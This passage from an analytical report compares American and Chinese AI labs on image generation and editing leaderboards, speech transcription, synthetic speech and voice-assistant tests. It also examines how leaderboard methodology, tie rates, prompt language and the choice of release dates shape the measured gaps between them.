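| Alibaba | China | 1,254 ± 7 | 1,088 ± 10 | 1,076 ± 8 |
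| ByteDance | China | 1,249 ± 4 | 1,079 ± 8 | 1,106 ± 8 |
| MiniMax | China | 1,198 ± 11 | 861 ± 9 | not listed |
| Nvidia | US | 1,164 ± 7 | 993 ± 8 | not listed |
| Tencent | China | 1,151 ± 3 | 994 ± 9 | 1,087 ± 10 |
| HiDream | China | 1,115 ± 4 | 1,020 ± 8 | 1,067 ± 9 |
| Z.ai | China | 1,012 ± 9 | 889 ± 7 | 781 ± 9 |

Much of the gap between the two countries is OpenAI's lead over everyone else. On Arena, OpenAI was 174 points ahead of Alibaba, but it was also 100 points ahead of Google. Meta's 12-point lead over Alibaba means winning only 52% of votes between the two. Still, five American labs were ahead of every Chinese lab in both generation rankings, and a sixth, the start-up Reve, was ahead of them on Arena.

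Chinese labs were closer to US labs in image editing than in image generation. Tencent trailed OpenAI by 201 points in generation but by 94 in editing. ByteDance was level with SpaceXAI in editing and two points behind Google, well within the margin of error. A lab's place in one ranking is only a rough guide to its place in the other, even though many of the same models appear in both.

The release dates in Artificial Analysis's tables give a rough estimate of how far Chinese image models lag behind US ones. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, released in July 2026, scored 12 points below Google's Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025, so it was about eight months behind at release. In image editing, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, also from July, scored just below Google's Nano Banana 2, from February, so it was about five months behind. If those two near-ties are counted as level, the lags shorten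 to seven months and three months. Kimi K3, another July release, was five to seven weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's text index, but it comes from a different lab.

On 29 November, Arena's (2026) ranking for art prompts included a newer ByteDance model, Seedream 5.5, with 1,307 points. Seedream 5.0 Pro had 1,258, and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, had 1,422. If Seedream 5.5 were also 49 points better than its predecessor on prompts of all kinds, its overall rating would be about 1,298. OpenAI's lead over the best Chinese model would then be about 130 points, which means OpenAI's model would win about 68% of votes between the two.

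The same page lists Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open-weight model for art prompts, at 86% of the frontier score. As with text ratings, that percentage has no clear meaning. The gap is about 200 points, so OpenAI's model would win about 76% of votes against it.

A Chinese lab led Arena's ranking as recently as autumn 2025. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 joined on 4 October, and *HunyuanImage 3.0 uses reinforcement learning and thinking tokens to better understand prompts* reported that it held first place, ahead of Google's and ByteDance's models. By 16 December it had dropped to eighth in *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), published under Arena's former name, LMArena. Tencent was still the highest-ranked Chinese lab, but OpenAI was 112 points ahead of it. Over the following 11 months the gap grew from 112 points to 174, although several Chinese labs released better models.

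### Two leads from spring 2026

OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 entered Arena's ranking on 21 April 2026. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) put the model's lead at over 240 points, the largest in the ranking's history. Under the rating formula, a 240-point lead means winning about 80% of votes, counting each tie as half a win.

In June, GPT Image 2 also led Artificial Analysis' public *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with 1,339 points. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, from the Chinese company HiDream, had 1,265. A 74-point lead means winning about 60% of votes between the two models. On Arena, GPT Image 2 led the runner-up by over 240 points, so its lead over the best Chinese model must have been at least that large. OpenAI's lead over China therefore looks large on Arena but only moderate on Artificial Analysis.

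Part of the difference is due to timing. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 didn't exist in April, and Arena seems to have rated only an earlier HiDream model since then. Arena's first score for GPT-Image-2 was also provisional. On 5 May, Arena updated it to reflect votes from the site's full user base, explaining that scores settle as more of the public uses a model. In mid-November an OpenAI model with 110,696 votes, almost certainly GPT-Image-2, was rated 1,382. That was 126 points above the best Google model from before October, which implies that the OpenAI model would win 67% of votes between the two.

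The two sites also ask different people to judge different pictures. Arena's users mostly type whatever they want to see. Artificial Analysis writes its own prompts and spreads them evenly over ten kinds of use, such as advertising, film and interface design, and nine abilities, such as lettering, layout and anatomy. If a lab is especially good at lettering, its lead will depend on how many prompts require lettering.

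Artificial Analysis also replaces some prompts every month. It flags a prompt for removal if the higher-rated model wins on it no more often than chance, because such prompts don't help to distinguish between models. Removing them may widen the measured gaps, since lower-rated models do at least as well on them as higher-rated ones.

Ties can also change the size of a lead. Suppose one model wins 80% of the votes in which people choose a side. Its lead is about 196 points if 15% of all votes are ties, but about 141 points if 36% are. These tie rates match those recorded by two text arenas, one Chinese and one American.

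The sites also don't always run a model at the same setting. Arena tested GPT-Image-2 at medium quality, while Artificial Analysis used high. The lower setting should have made OpenAI's lead smaller on Arena, so it can't explain why the lead was larger there.

### Why ratings from different months don't compare

On Artificial Analysis, the score of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 fell from 1,265 points in June to 1,105 in late September. If the drop reflected a decline in quality, the September version would lose 72% of votes to the June version. Other models' scores also fell, but by different amounts.

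| Model | Lab | June | Late September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 1,339 | 1,171 | −168 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 1,265 | 1,105 | −160 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | HiDream | 1,265 | 1,020 | −245 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1,255 | 1,124 | −131 |
| Cosmos3-Super (agentic) | Nvidia | 1,230 | 993 | −237 |
| ERNIE Image | Baidu | 1,167 | 913 | −254 |

The most likely explanation is that Artificial Analysis changed both its scale and its voters. The June ranking used votes from visitors to its public arena. By September, the firm was using a panel recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and kept only public votes cast before 2026. It also now fixes the scale by setting FLUX.2 [dev], a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, at 1,000 points.

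A new zero point would have lowered every rating by the same amount, so the different drops must come from the new votes and prompts, or from ratings that were still unsettled in June. HiDream's model was level with GPT Image 1.5 in June but 85 points behind it in September. Over the same period, GPT Image 2's lead over HiDream's model grew from 74 points to 151, which means it would win about 70% of votes between the two. The new voters don't seem to have been harsher on Chinese models in particular, because Nvidia's model fell almost as far as HiDream's.

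This change is much larger than the margins of error suggest. HiDream's model had a margin of 8 points in September, yet it fell 85 points further than GPT Image 1.5 between the two tables. A small margin means that a similar group of people would probably vote the same way on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how a different group would vote.

Arena's ratings have been steadier. GPT Image 1.5 had 1,264 points there in December 2025 and 1,248 in the February 2026 rankings that OpenEnvision Lab copied. An earlier copy of Arena's table shows that the highest ratings of OpenAI, Alibaba and ByteDance each moved by no more than a point between late October and mid-November. Even so, comparing the gap between two models at each date is safer than comparing one model's rating over time.

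### What voters can miss

A voter chooses the picture they like better, which isn't always the more accurate one. If a prompt asks for a diagram of the heart, many people will prefer a clear, attractive drawing and not notice that a valve is in the wrong place. Artificial Analysis tries to reduce this problem by showing voters short hints about what to check and making them look at both pictures for a minimum time, but voters still have to know what a correct picture looks like or look it up.

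Mistakes in lettering are easier to see, and Arena ranks models separately on prompts that involve text. In that ranking on 9 April, Google was first with 1,292 points and OpenAI was 36 points behind, although OpenAI had led the overall ranking in February (Arena, 2026). No Chinese lab was in the top 11. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the new model improved on its predecessor more in text (91 points) than overall (79 points).

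Duke University says GPT-Image-2 leads because it plans where objects should go and how words should be spelled before drawing. If that is right, its advantage should be largest on posters, menus and diagrams, and smaller on simple portraits. An overall rating averages these, so for a customer who needs only one kind of picture, the gap between two labs could be much larger or smaller than the rating suggests.

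All of Artificial Analysis's prompts are in English, which is a particular problem for a comparison with Chinese labs. To write Chinese characters in a picture, a model must place every stroke correctly, while long English passages are harder to lay out. A lab that had worked mainly on Chinese lettering would get little credit for it in an English-language ranking, even if its customers cared about it most.

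### Testing models before launch

Developers can submit a model anonymously for voting before they release it. When Microsoft announced MAI-Image-2.6 on 10 August, the model already ranked second on Arena, so Arena's users must have voted on it before the announcement. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* had also used an Arena ranking to advertise the model's predecessor.

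Private testing can inflate a lab's score when the lab tries several variants and publishes only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, each with a margin of error of 10 points either way. The highest score will on average be about 8 points too high, purely by luck. That is enough to change the order in the middle of the ranking, where several labs are within a few points of one another, but it's small compared with OpenAI's lead over Alibaba.

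Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. New votes remove the luck, but a lab can still use repeated testing to learn what Arena's voters like and choose the variant that suits them. The more often it tests, the more it learns. The chosen model is better at pleasing those voters but may not please other people any better.

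### Chinese voters and Chinese prompts

*FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena built for Chinese users. The team, based at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, opened the site in September 2024 and advertised it on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to reach people outside the technology industry. Only 15% of votes were ties, compared with 36% in a sample from the American arena, probably because FlagEval-Arena's voters can call one answer "better" or "much better".

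In March 2025, Chinese models held the first two places for image generation. Kolors, from the video company Kuaishou, had 1,076 points and ByteDance's Doubao Image 2.0 had 1,048, while OpenAI's DALL-E 3 was third with 1,009. The 67-point gap between Kolors and DALL-E 3 means Kolors would win about 60% of votes between the two. The margins of error were wide, at 18 to 26 points, because each model had only about 3,000 votes.

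DALL-E 3 was the only American model among the six listed, and it was already a year and a half old. Voters anywhere might have preferred the newer models' pictures, so the votes don't show that Chinese voters prefer Chinese models. Testing for that preference would require Chinese and American voters to judge the same current models on the same prompts.

In Hong Kong, HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* also praised ByteDance's and Baidu's products for creating and revising images. DeepSeek is strong in text, but the evaluation found its image model, Janus-Pro, disappointing. Artificial Analysis's voters also rated Janus-Pro poorly, placing it second from last among 165 models in September.

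A benchmark can also include Chinese users by balancing its prompts between languages. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,000 Chinese and 2,000 English prompts for *WeGenBench*. Half of each set is about general scenes and half is about text inside the picture. They collected the general prompts separately in each language instead of translating them. Of these, the Chinese prompts more often ask for portraits or complex interactions, while the English ones are more often short or specify something to leave out.

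This makes the prompts realistic but complicates comparisons between languages. A model that scores lower on the Chinese half could be worse at understanding Chinese or worse at portraits. Comparing two models on the same half avoids the problem. Readers could then compare a lab's lead on the English prompts with its lead on the Chinese ones, which they can't do with either large arena's overall ratings.

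WeGenBench uses AI models as judges instead of human voters. The judges separately score how well a picture matches the prompt, how attractive it is and how accurate its text is, so a beautiful background doesn't make up for a spelling mistake. Liang and colleagues found that the scores correlate strongly with human judgements. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues found that the best AI judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human votes only 49% of the time, but judges have improved since then. Another concern is that several of WeGenBench's creators work for Tencent, which makes its own image generators.

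### Video generation

Labs probably rank differently in video than in still images, so the large American lead in still images is poor evidence of a similar lead in video. In the March 2025 video ranking by Zheng and colleagues, Kuaishou's Kling 1.5 was first with 1,174 points and MiniMax's model was second with 1,108, ahead of Gen-3 from the American company Runway with 1,078. Kling's lead over Runway corresponds to winning about 63% of votes between the two, although Kling had only 328 votes and the voters were Chinese. All of these models now have newer rivals. In August and September 2026, Arena added video models from ByteDance, Alibaba, MiniMax, HiDream, Google and SpaceXAI, but none from OpenAI or Microsoft, the two leaders in still images on Arena.

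## Tests of speech recognition, synthetic speech and spoken conversation

"Voice" covers transcribing speech, producing it and holding a spoken conversation. In the second half of 2026, Alibaba's model transcribed English with fewer errors than any American lab's, and listeners liked its synthetic English speech about as much as the best American model's. On a 100-point index of spoken conversation, Alibaba's best model scored eight to ten points below the best models from SpaceXAI, Google and OpenAI.

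The table shows each lab's best result. The transcription figures, for which lower is better, come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in late November. The speech ratings come from its *Speech Arena Leaderboard* in early August, and the conversation scores from its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in early December.

| Lab | Country | English transcription errors | Synthetic speech rating | Conversation index |
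|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | 1.7% | 1,227 ± 16 | 75.7 |
| Microsoft | US | 2.0% | 1,122 ± 13 | no score |
| SpaceXAI | US | 2.3% | 1,101 ± 19 | 85.5 |
| StepFun | China | 2.5% | 1,199 ± 16 | no score |
| Google | US | 2.6% | 1,212 ± 13 | 84.7 |
| OpenAI | US | 3.3% | 1,102 ± 12 | 83.3 |
| Amazon | US | 4.1% | 1,062 ± 12 | no score |
| MiniMax | China | no score | 1,172 ± 12 | no score |

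SpaceXAI leads this table in conversation but is near the bottom in synthetic speech. A lab's results can differ this much because labs usually build a separate model for each ability, and each model needs different training. Alibaba's three results, for example, come from three models. A transcription model learns from recordings paired with accurate transcripts, while a synthetic voice needs clean recordings of expressive speakers. Conversation also requires reasoning and well-timed replies.

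### Transcribing English

The standard measure of transcription is the word error rate. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* defines it as

WER = (S + I + D) / N

where S is the number of words the model got wrong, I the number it added, D the number it left out, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "the ship leaves at nine tonight" and the model writes "the sheep leaves at nine", it has made two errors in six words, a rate of 33%. Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so testers usually count characters instead and report a character error rate. Neither measure takes account of how serious a mistake is. Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" counts the same as writing "a" for "the".

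At the top of the English ranking, Alibaba's model makes only three fewer errors per thousand words than Microsoft's, which is about 17 times faster. The gap between Alibaba and OpenAI is more noticeable. If errors were independent, Alibaba's model would transcribe a 40-word request without a mistake 50% of the time, and OpenAI's would do so 26% of the time. Both real figures are probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings.

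Alibaba's lead is recent. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 2.0 of this test in early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3 ASR Flash had an error rate of 5.9%, twice the 2.9% of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. Part of that gap may have arisen because Qwen3 ASR Flash can't take long recordings, so Artificial Analysis has to cut company earnings calls into pieces of about 30 seconds, which removes context. Later changes to the test explain little of Alibaba's improvement, since Scribe v2, from the voice company ElevenLabs, scored 2.3% then and scores 2.2% on the current version.

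The result also applies only to Alibaba's specialised model. Among general-purpose models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash gets 13.5% of words wrong and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 2.8% wrong. Someone who tested a general-purpose model from each lab could reasonably conclude that Alibaba was far behind.

### Transcribing Chinese

No independent test seems to compare the newest models from both countries in Mandarin. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese developers' own reports.

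In January 2026 Alibaba tested its own models against GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao on the same recordings. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reported a "clear advantage" for Alibaba in Mandarin. Around the same time, Artificial Analysis ranked a model from the same Alibaba family near the bottom in English. Alibaba therefore seems to lead Google in Mandarin but trail it in English, although the two comparisons had different testers and didn't use exactly the same models.

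Alibaba's later reports, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (September 2026) and *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (October 2026), also use a weaker OpenAI model for comparison, GPT-4o Transcribe. It gets 4.0% of words wrong on Artificial Analysis's English test, compared with 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT Transcribe, so beating it doesn't establish a lead over GPT Transcribe. The October report's comparison with Microsoft is fairer because it includes the company's newest model, MAI-Transcribe-2.

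Chinese labs' speech recognition models have similar error rates in standard Mandarin. In November, Tencent reported a character error rate of 4.64% for its new model, against 4.77% for the best competitor, FunASR Flash. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares the model only with other Chinese ones. *FireRedASR2S* (2026) reports error rates of 2.89% for a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu, 3.69% for Doubao and 3.76% for Qwen3-ASR. Tencent and Xiaohongshu used different recordings, so their results can't be compared directly. On 19 sets of dialect recordings, Xiaohongshu's model had an error rate of 11.55%, four times its rate in standard Mandarin.

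The labs differ much more on dialects, but the size of the gap depends on who chose the recordings. Alibaba's September report used a private collection covering 16 dialects. Alibaba's model had an average error rate of 9.40%, compared with 16.77% for Doubao and 20.40% for a preview of Tencent's model. On the dialect of Wenzhou, a city in eastern China, Alibaba's rate was 14% and both rivals' were about 65%. But Wenzhou was one of nine dialects that the models had to translate into Mandarin, so a rival that accurately transcribed the dialect words would have scored badly.

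In October, Alibaba tested its next model against the same Tencent preview on public dialect recordings. Alibaba's model averaged 4.55% and Tencent's 4.61%. Tencent's preview had trailed by 11 points on Alibaba's private recordings but trailed by only 0.06 points on the public ones, even though Alibaba used a newer model in the public test. Tencent may have tuned its model to the public sets, or Alibaba's private recordings may resemble its own training data, which would favor its models.

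It's also unclear which of the two labs leads now, because each tested its newest model against an older one from the other. Tencent's November report has results for Qwen3 ASR Flash but not for Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR. Alibaba tested Tencent's preview but not its finished model, which lowered the error rate on KeSpeech, a collection of standard Mandarin and eight related dialects, from 5.17% to 3.77%.

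*GigaSpeechBench* (2026) is a common test for labs in both countries and includes ten hours of recordings for each of six Chinese dialects and six English accents. In one comparison of 14 error rates, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-Flash and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each had the lower rate seven times. Google's model led by as much as 19 points and Alibaba's by as much as 11, so a selection of only a few of those recordings could have made either lab look clearly better. Both labs have since released more accurate models.

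### Producing speech

In Artificial Analysis's Speech Arena, listeners hear two models read the same text and choose the one that sounds more natural. A statistical fit turns the votes into ratings, as it does for generated images. In early August, Simba 3.2 from the American company Speechify had 1,229 points and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus had 1,227. Google was 15 points behind Alibaba, so it would be expected to lose about 52% of votes between the two. Two other Chinese companies, StepFun and MiniMax, were also ahead of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

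In this ranking, Alibaba's best model would beat OpenAI's best, TTS-1 HD, 67% of the time. But TTS-1 HD dates from November 2023, and the ranking leaves out OpenAI's newer gpt-4o-mini-tts. The gap shows that OpenAI's older voices are no longer competitive, but it doesn't measure how good a voice OpenAI can make.

Alibaba improved quickly here too. Its Qwen3 TTS Flash, from September 2025, had 933 points in the same August table. Listeners would prefer Alibaba's model from ten months later over it in 84% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) reports that Alibaba first led the ranking in June 2026, when only 24 points separated the top five models. With gaps this small, the order changes easily. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition* reported that Alibaba was two points ahead of Speechify, but by August Speechify led by two points. Both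 leads were far smaller than the 16-point margin of error.

Both Google and Alibaba have released new voices since then. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS on 23 September with support for 130 languages (Deutscher, 2026, *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*). Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS reached first place in another Artificial Analysis ranking, the Controlled Voice Arena, with 1,177 points, according to *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一* from 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service. That score can't be compared with the 1,227 of Alibaba's earlier model, which comes from the separate ranking of companies' own voices.

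Google's published results don't show which lab is ahead. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* compares the company's new models with those of ElevenLabs, OpenAI and two American start-ups, Cartesia and Inworld, but not with any Chinese lab's. Mandarin is not among the seven languages in its table of listener votes.

Those votes do show how much the results depend on the language. Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 was seven points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS in English but 63 points behind it in Mexican Spanish. Google's cheaper Flash-Lite model beat Flash by 26 points in English but lost to it by 80 in Japanese. The Speech Arena lets users select only American and British accents, so its ratings are of little use to a customer looking for the lab with the best Mandarin voice. Alibaba's July model supports 16 languages and several Chinese dialects, and its listeners in China may rate it quite differently.

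### Measuring synthetic speech without voters

Testers can also measure synthetic speech automatically. For intelligibility, they run the speech through a recognition model and calculate the word error rate against the script. For voice copying, they use a model that converts a recording into a list of numbers describing the speaker's voice. If a is the list for the real speaker and b the list for the copy, their similarity is

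similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. These measures are cheap and repeatable, but a flat, robotic voice can be perfectly intelligible. The recognition model also makes mistakes of its own. If it mishears 2% of ordinary human speech, it can't reliably separate two synthetic voices that score 1.8% and 2.1%.

No independent set of intelligibility and similarity scores seems to cover the leading closed models of both countries. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), which opened in September, covers several languages and voice copying but concentrates on open-source models.

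Google instead cites an index from the start-up Hume AI that combines reliability and expressiveness. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS scored 0.920, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts 0.740 and ElevenLabs v3 0.706. ElevenLabs beat Google by 5.00 to 4.58 on another measure, how closely the variation in a voice resembles a human's. Hume is not fully independent of Google, because its founder, Alan Cowen, now works at Google and co-wrote the announcement of the new models.

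### Chained and direct voice assistants

Developers build voice assistants in two main ways. A chained system, also called a cascade, uses one model to transcribe what the user says, a text model to write a reply, and a third model to read the reply aloud. A direct speech-to-speech model does all of this in a single model that takes in audio and produces audio.

A chained system can use any text model, so it improves as soon as text models do. But the transcript loses the speaker's tone, a transcription mistake affects every later step, and each step adds delay. A direct model can detect hesitation or annoyance and start replying sooner, but it has to reason while keeping up a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 combines the two approaches. Its voice model talks to the user and passes difficult reasoning and the use of software tools to a separate model.

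Chained systems make it harder to compare labs because the parts often come from different companies. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, Deepgram's standard system uses its own models for recognition and speech but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for the reply, and Inworld's uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the reply. A good result for either would be partly due to another lab's text model.

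### Ability lost when a question is spoken

Models tend to reason less well aloud than in writing. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) defines the loss on a set of tasks T as

VRG(T) = E[P_text(t) − P_voice(t)]

or the average, over the tasks t, of the accuracy achievable in text minus the accuracy achievable by voice. If a text model solves 80% of the tasks and a voice model 55%, the gap is 25 points. The paper compares voice systems with text models built for accuracy, because a voice model is designed to answer quickly even when someone types the question. Its gap therefore measures everything a user gives up by switching to voice, including the benefit of longer reasoning. It doesn't isolate the effect of hearing a question instead of reading it. After testing 12 systems, the paper concluded that the difficulty was probably fundamental.

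The loss grows with the difficulty of the task. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had an average gap between text and speech of 3.1% on mostly easy questions and 19.7% on questions that needed more reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi-Audio-7B lost more than 20% on the harder questions. Both are small, older models, so these figures are weak evidence of how much current flagships lose or whether Chinese models lose more than American ones.

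A loss of this size could reverse the ranking of two labs. If one lab's model scores 80% in text and loses 20 points in speech, while another's scores 70% and loses five, the second lab trails by ten points in text but leads by five in speech.

Training may explain part of the loss. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question eight times, four after reading it and four after hearing it. The method scores the answers to spoken questions relative to one another because, compared with the answers to written questions, they would nearly always look worse, and the model would learn little from the best of them. If such training works on large models, a lab could catch up in voice without improving its text model.

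Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced a test for this kind of loss, with 1,000 spoken logic and counting questions. One type of question lists belongings and asks how many are fruit. Another describes steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the start. Chinese models now hold three of the top four places. Ant Group's Ming-3.0-audio-flash gets 99.8% right, StepFun's StepAudio 3 Realtime 99.7% and Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus 99.2%.

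The best voice models make few mistakes on short problems like these, so the test is no longer much use for judging which lab is better. StepFun's model gets three questions wrong and Google's Gemini 4 Live gets 17 wrong. Anyone can download the questions, so some models may have trained on them. Three of the four question types have only two possible answers, so guessing would get more than a third of the marks.

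### Timing, tasks and callers' preferences

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the firm's other conversation tests. The turn-taking test measures whether a model waits through a pause, answers once the speaker has finished, responds to an interruption, and keeps talking when the listener only says "mm-hmm". The customer-service test, τ-Voice, has 150 tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. An AI model plays the caller, and the model under test passes if the company's records end up correct. In the Speech Agent Arena, paid participants do the same task with two models whose names are hidden and choose the one they prefer. The table shows the results in early December, with a dash where there is no score.

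| Model | Lab | Spoken reasoning | Turn-taking | Customer service | Arena rating | Delay before speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | StepFun | 99.7% | 98.9% | – | – | 8.8 s |
| Phonic 1.1 | Phonic | 99.5% | – | 82.8% | 1,051 | 0.8 s |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | Alibaba | 99.2% | 98.4% | 54.6% | 844 | 1.5 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | SpaceXAI | 98.5% | 97.0% | 71.6% | 1,062 | 0.8 s |
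| Gemini 4 Live | Google | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 949 | 0.4 s |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | OpenAI | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 984 | 1.3 s |

StepFun's model came first in turn-taking, but it took almost nine seconds on average to start answering the spoken reasoning questions. Its accuracy may depend on the extra thinking time, in which case American labs have made a different trade-off between accuracy and speed.

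American models are clearly ahead in customer service. Google leads Alibaba by 20 points, and the American start-up Phonic did better than any of the large labs. OpenAI's result isn't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis gave GPT-Live-1 extra instructions to pass reasoning to its second model.

Callers also preferred the American models. The ratings imply that Grok Voice 3.0 would win 78% of comparisons with Alibaba's model and GPT-Live-1 would win 69%. But Alibaba's model completed the requested action in 87.4% of the Arena's tool-based conversations, compared with 88.3% for GPT-Live-1. In these simpler tasks, Alibaba trailed OpenAI mainly in how much people liked the conversation.

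Speed doesn't fully explain the preference. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) found that people generally preferred faster-responding models, and mentioned Alibaba's delay of 1.54 seconds. The December results fit that pattern less well. Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 0.4 seconds and scores 949 points, while the high-reasoning version of the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live takes three seconds and scores 1,063. Artificial Analysis also noticed that the preferred models sounded more natural and produced fewer odd noises, which may matter more than speed.

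Alibaba's Arena rating is less settled than the others. In September it was 699, plus or minus 40, based on only 186 conversations, while most models had taken part in more than 600. By December it had risen by 145 points, while most other models' ratings had risen by 20 to 65. A comparison made in September would have greatly exaggerated the gap.

The choice of tests affects the overall index too. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in June with equal weights for spoken reasoning, turn-taking and customer service. In August it replaced turn-taking, in which Chinese models do well, with the Arena's preference ratings and task completion. With the June weights, Alibaba would score 84.1 in the December results and Google's Gemini 4 Live 89.3, a gap of 5.2 points instead of 9.0. Even on the current index, Alibaba scores higher (75.7) than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 (72.5), which led in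 June.

These results mainly compare Alibaba with American labs, in English. ByteDance's Doubao speech models don't appear in any of Artificial Analysis's three voice rankings, MiniMax has no entry in the conversation ranking, and StepFun and Ant Group have only partial results there. All the τ-Voice tasks are in English. An earlier version included a caller with a strong Sichuan accent, but she also spoke in English. There appears to be no independent test in which current American and Chinese models hold the same conversations in Mandarin, so the American lead in customer service may not apply to callers in China.

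## Release dates as evidence of a lag

In autumn 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52, 64 or 93 days behind the American leaders, depending on which date is used. All three figures compare it with Claude Fable 5.1 on the same index. The lag would be longer if it included the time American labs spent testing finished models before release, but outsiders seldom know how long that was.

### Which date counts

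A model can have five dates: when its developer finishes training it, lets employees use it, gives selected customers a preview, sells access to everyone through an app or an API and, for an open-weight model, publishes the weights. The end of training would show most directly when a lab gained an ability, but most published estimates of the lag use public release dates because those are on record for both countries.

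Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The first public closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September.

| Date counted for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Event | Days after Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot opens the API | 52 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights | 64 |
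| 3 December | Raschka makes the calculation | 93 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the same model on all three dates, so only the choice of date separates the shortest lag from the longest.

The choice of index can affect the measured lag more than the choice of release date. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. On the Intelligence Index, the first American model to score higher came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot published the weights less than two weeks after the announcement, so most of the difference comes from the index, although Artificial Analysis produces both indexes.

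The two indexes also give different results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, two points more than Fable 5.1, and Willison found that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, so the lag on that index was between three and seven and a half weeks at the API launch.

### How gaps jump at launches

A score gap can stay the same for weeks and then change in a day when a lab releases a new model. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, Artificial Analysis calculated that publishing its weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which put the unchanged Kimi model about 10 points behind.

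The same thing happened in April. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the version of the index then in use, three points behind the best American models. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 60 according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). This doubled the gap to six points.

A new American model doesn't change the backward lag in this way. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an American model had first reached Kimi's level on 1 September. Raschka would have found a lag of 93 days even without Fable 5.2.

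Because a lag keeps growing until the follower's next release, launch day is a bad time to measure it, although that is when most people write about it. If a lab is L months behind when it releases a model and replaces that model after T months, its lag rises from L to L + T and averages

average lag = L + T/2

If Moonshot were always 52 days (1.7 months) behind at launch and released a better model every six months, its lag would rise from 1.7 to 7.7 months between releases. The average would be 4.7 months, so the launch-day figure would understate the lag by almost two-thirds. Epoch AI's seven-month average for China avoids this understatement because it counts every day.

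### Models the public can't use

Anthropic's strongest models of spring 2026 show how far apart internal use, announcement and public release can be. Employees got access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but opened it only to selected users. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, where Fable 5 scored 160.

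Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index, so Fable 5 must have scored lower than Kimi. A Chinese lab had therefore passed Fable 5 by 23 October. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, the time China needed to catch up depends on which American date it is measured from, as follows.

| American date | Event | Time until Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch |
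|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's employees can use Mythos Preview | 241 days (7.9 months) |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it for selected users | 199 days (6.5 months) |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 136 days (4.5 months) |

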